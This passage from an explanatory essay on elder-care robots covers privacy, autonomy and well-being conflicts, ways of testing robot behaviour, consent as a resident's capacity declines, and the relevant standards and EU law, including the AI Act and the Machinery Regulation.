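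| A resident takes a call in her own room while she has a visitor | The autonomy of the caller and the resident, and the visitor's privacy | The visitor is a carer in the middle of a treatment |
| A monitoring robot follows a resident to the room of someone who is ill in bed | The resident's well-being and the sick person's privacy | The resident is frail or forgetful, or has been inside for hours |
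| A robot watches a sleeping resident from across the room because he refused close filming, and can't detect any movement | His privacy and his well-being | How long it has detected no movement |

In four of these cases, the privacy at stake belongs to someone other than the robot's user. A developer who interviewed only the user would not have asked the woman ill in bed what she thought.

Ramanayake and Nallur want a care home to observe how a robot handles each of their seven cases and compare this with the home's own policy, so that nobody is surprised later. They do not provide correct answers, so the test can show whether the robot suits the home, but a home with a bad policy would pass a robot that behaves badly. They warn that handling all seven cases would not make a robot ethical, and invite others to add to the list.

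Ramanayake and Nallur name four main concerns about these robots (privacy, well-being, autonomy and availability), but none of the seven cases tests availability. An obvious addition is a case in which two residents call a robot that has enough battery to reach only one of them. The set also needs a case like Marie's, where requests that are harmless individually form a harmful pattern, and one like Emma's, where the user asks for something that will hurt her.

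A manufacturer that knows the seven cases could also program a good response to each and neglect other situations. Testers can make this harder by changing the details. The robot's response should probably change if they replace the painkiller with a heart drug, but it should stay the same if they replace a 75-year-old with a 42-year-old who faces the same risk. Comparing the robot's responses to the original and changed cases can reveal a fault even when the testers disagree about the right answer to either case.

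### What written scenarios cannot show

As in the Annie survey, people who read the same story may imagine different robots. Soares and colleagues showed participants pictures of six robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. About half chose one of the two most humanlike. Those who imagined a more humanlike robot tended to rate its behaviour as more acceptable, though the correlation was weak (0.14). The average rating therefore combines judgements of different imagined robots, and the home may buy a robot unlike any of them.

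The writer of a story also decides what the robot perceives. Lena always hears and understands the refusal, but a real robot may not. In *Do you wanna dance?*, a study of a robot that gives medication advice in a pharmacy setting, one participant felt disempowered when the robot continued the conversation without registering what she had said about her allergies. A survey about whether robots should respect patients' choices would not have revealed this problem.

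Most readers also have no personal stake in the answer. Only 11.5% of participants in the study by Soares and colleagues had ever needed care themselves. Among the Finnish residents, those who needed the most care reacted slightly less strongly to the story and supposed that they would get used to anything. That sounds more like resignation, though developers could take it as acceptance. If a frail resident raises no objection after a month with the robot, someone should ask her whether she thinks objecting would change anything.

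Trials with real robots and the older people who will use them are therefore necessary. In many such trials, though, a hidden operator controls the robot, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. People then react partly to the operator's judgement, and the robot may behave worse without the operator. *What helps, what hinders?* reports focus groups about using a robot in group therapy for people with dementia. Participants worried that this method would deceive the people in the therapy group, and also discussed voluntariness and how to respond respectfully when someone refuses the robot. Besides a signed consent form, a trial with people who have dementia needs a way to notice refusal as it happens, such as when someone turns away.

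Trials are also too short to find rare failures. In the home with 40 residents and four refusals a day, one of which involves a medicine that is dangerous to miss, the robot would deal with 28 dangerous refusals in four weeks. If it wrongly stayed silent about 2% of them, there would be a 57% chance (0.98²⁸) that it made no such mistake during the trial, and the staff might conclude that it was safe. Four weeks would be long enough to find everyday problems, such as reminders that are too loud or a voice that residents hate.

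A home could therefore use simulation to test rare and dangerous combinations, and a supervised trial to learn what daily life with the robot is like. During the trial, the robot could tell a nurse what it intends to do and wait for her approval before it contacts anyone else. Every time she stops it, the developers learn about a case their rules handle badly. Her presence would affect the residents' privacy, so they would need to know about it.

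### Changing the robot after delivery

A robot may stay in a home for years while the user's health, the staff and the medicines all change. In the enforcement layer's design, experts write and refine the rules, and an administrator sets the configuration and inspects the logs. The patient has neither role. The researchers mention a possible extension that would let her negotiate with the robot about what it must do, but they have not built it.

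The right to change a setting should depend on who bears the consequences. Annie can decide how loudly the robot speaks and whom it calls first, because these choices mostly affect her. The nurses should have a say in how many alerts they receive at night. Knowing the password doesn't entitle a daughter to switch on daily reports about her mother. Limits such as the ban on force should not be adjustable.

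Each change also needs a new check. The developers can rerun the conflict software within minutes, but finding out whether people accept the change takes longer. If a home doubles the time its robot waits outside the bathroom because the robot intruded too often, the home should ask the residents again after a few weeks, including those it had not disturbed.

**When capacity declines.** Suppose Annie, at 78, tells the robot never to inform her daughter about missed medicines. Four years later she has dementia, and a doctor finds that she can no longer make decisions about disclosure. The robot should stop treating her instruction as a command, because otherwise nobody can respond to her new situation. But it should keep the instruction, marked as made while she had capacity, because it is the best evidence of what she wanted. The robot should also show it to the people who now decide for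 her, since the law on capacity in England and Wales requires them to take her past wishes into account.

The robot should not decide when this moment has come. It could ask for a human assessment when a review is due or when Annie's behaviour changes sharply. Her refusals alone should not trigger one, because she would then risk losing her right to refuse each time she used it. Reviews must also be able to restore her control. An infection can leave an older person confused for a week, and if nobody updates the entry afterwards, the robot will keep ignoring decisions she is able to make.

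Consent to the robot itself needs the same attention. Annie may have welcomed the robot at 78 but push it away every morning at 82. Given her earlier agreement, it makes sense to find out what is bothering her and perhaps to try another voice or time of day, but that agreement is a poor reason to make her put up with a machine that frightens her.

The records that an investigator needs after a bad decision also describe Annie's daily life. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that documents every interaction, and a care worker elsewhere reviews the records several times a week. Under this arrangement, a robot that "only records" Annie's refusal of a drug still reports it to the care worker, but a few days late. That may be too late if she refused a heart drug, and if it was a painkiller, she may not expect the care worker to find out at all.

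The reviewers should judge each decision by what the robot could have known at the time. A home can help them by hiding the outcome until they have given an opinion, and by mixing cases that ended badly with similar ones that ended well. Otherwise the rules will change mainly after accidents. If a man dies in the bath, the home may shorten the robot's waiting time for everybody, although nobody has estimated how many more intrusions this will cause.

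People's views of robots may change as they get used to them. In the experiments with Lena, held in early 2021, participants had to imagine 2035. Developers should record when the evidence behind each rule was collected and decide when to ask people again. But a change of opinion does not always justify changing the rule. If residents stop objecting to cameras because every home now has them, the cameras may no longer bother them, or they may have given up objecting.

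### Standards and product law

The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, its standard on the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. It gives developers non-binding guidance on how to identify ethical hazards, assess the risks and reduce them, much as they would for physical hazards. It does not settle individual decisions, such as whether a robot should text Annie's doctor.

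The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard, covers personal care robots that fetch and carry, support a person's movements or transport people, but not medical devices. It deals with physical dangers such as collisions, so a robot could meet the standard and still read out Annie's prescriptions to her visitors. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly, so buyers should ask which edition the manufacturer used.

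In the European Union, the AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A care robot may fall into this category if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it performs a function that the Act lists, such as recognising emotions from a face or voice. Working with older people is not enough by itself, but the dressing robot's distress detector could make the robot high-risk. Its manufacturer would then have to manage risks throughout the robot's life, make it keep logs automatically, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. A care home using it would have to assign trained people to oversee it and generally keep its logs for at least six months. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed functions and from 2 August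 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers software that performs safety functions, and requires some machines to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Machines that act with some independence must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do. A care robot at a bathroom door should do this even if the law didn't require it.

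Under the regulation, a business that changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan for can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Choosing a waiting time from the range the manufacturer provides should not have this effect. A care home that wants to replace the robot's rules about falls with its own should ask the manufacturer to make and test the change, or get legal advice first.
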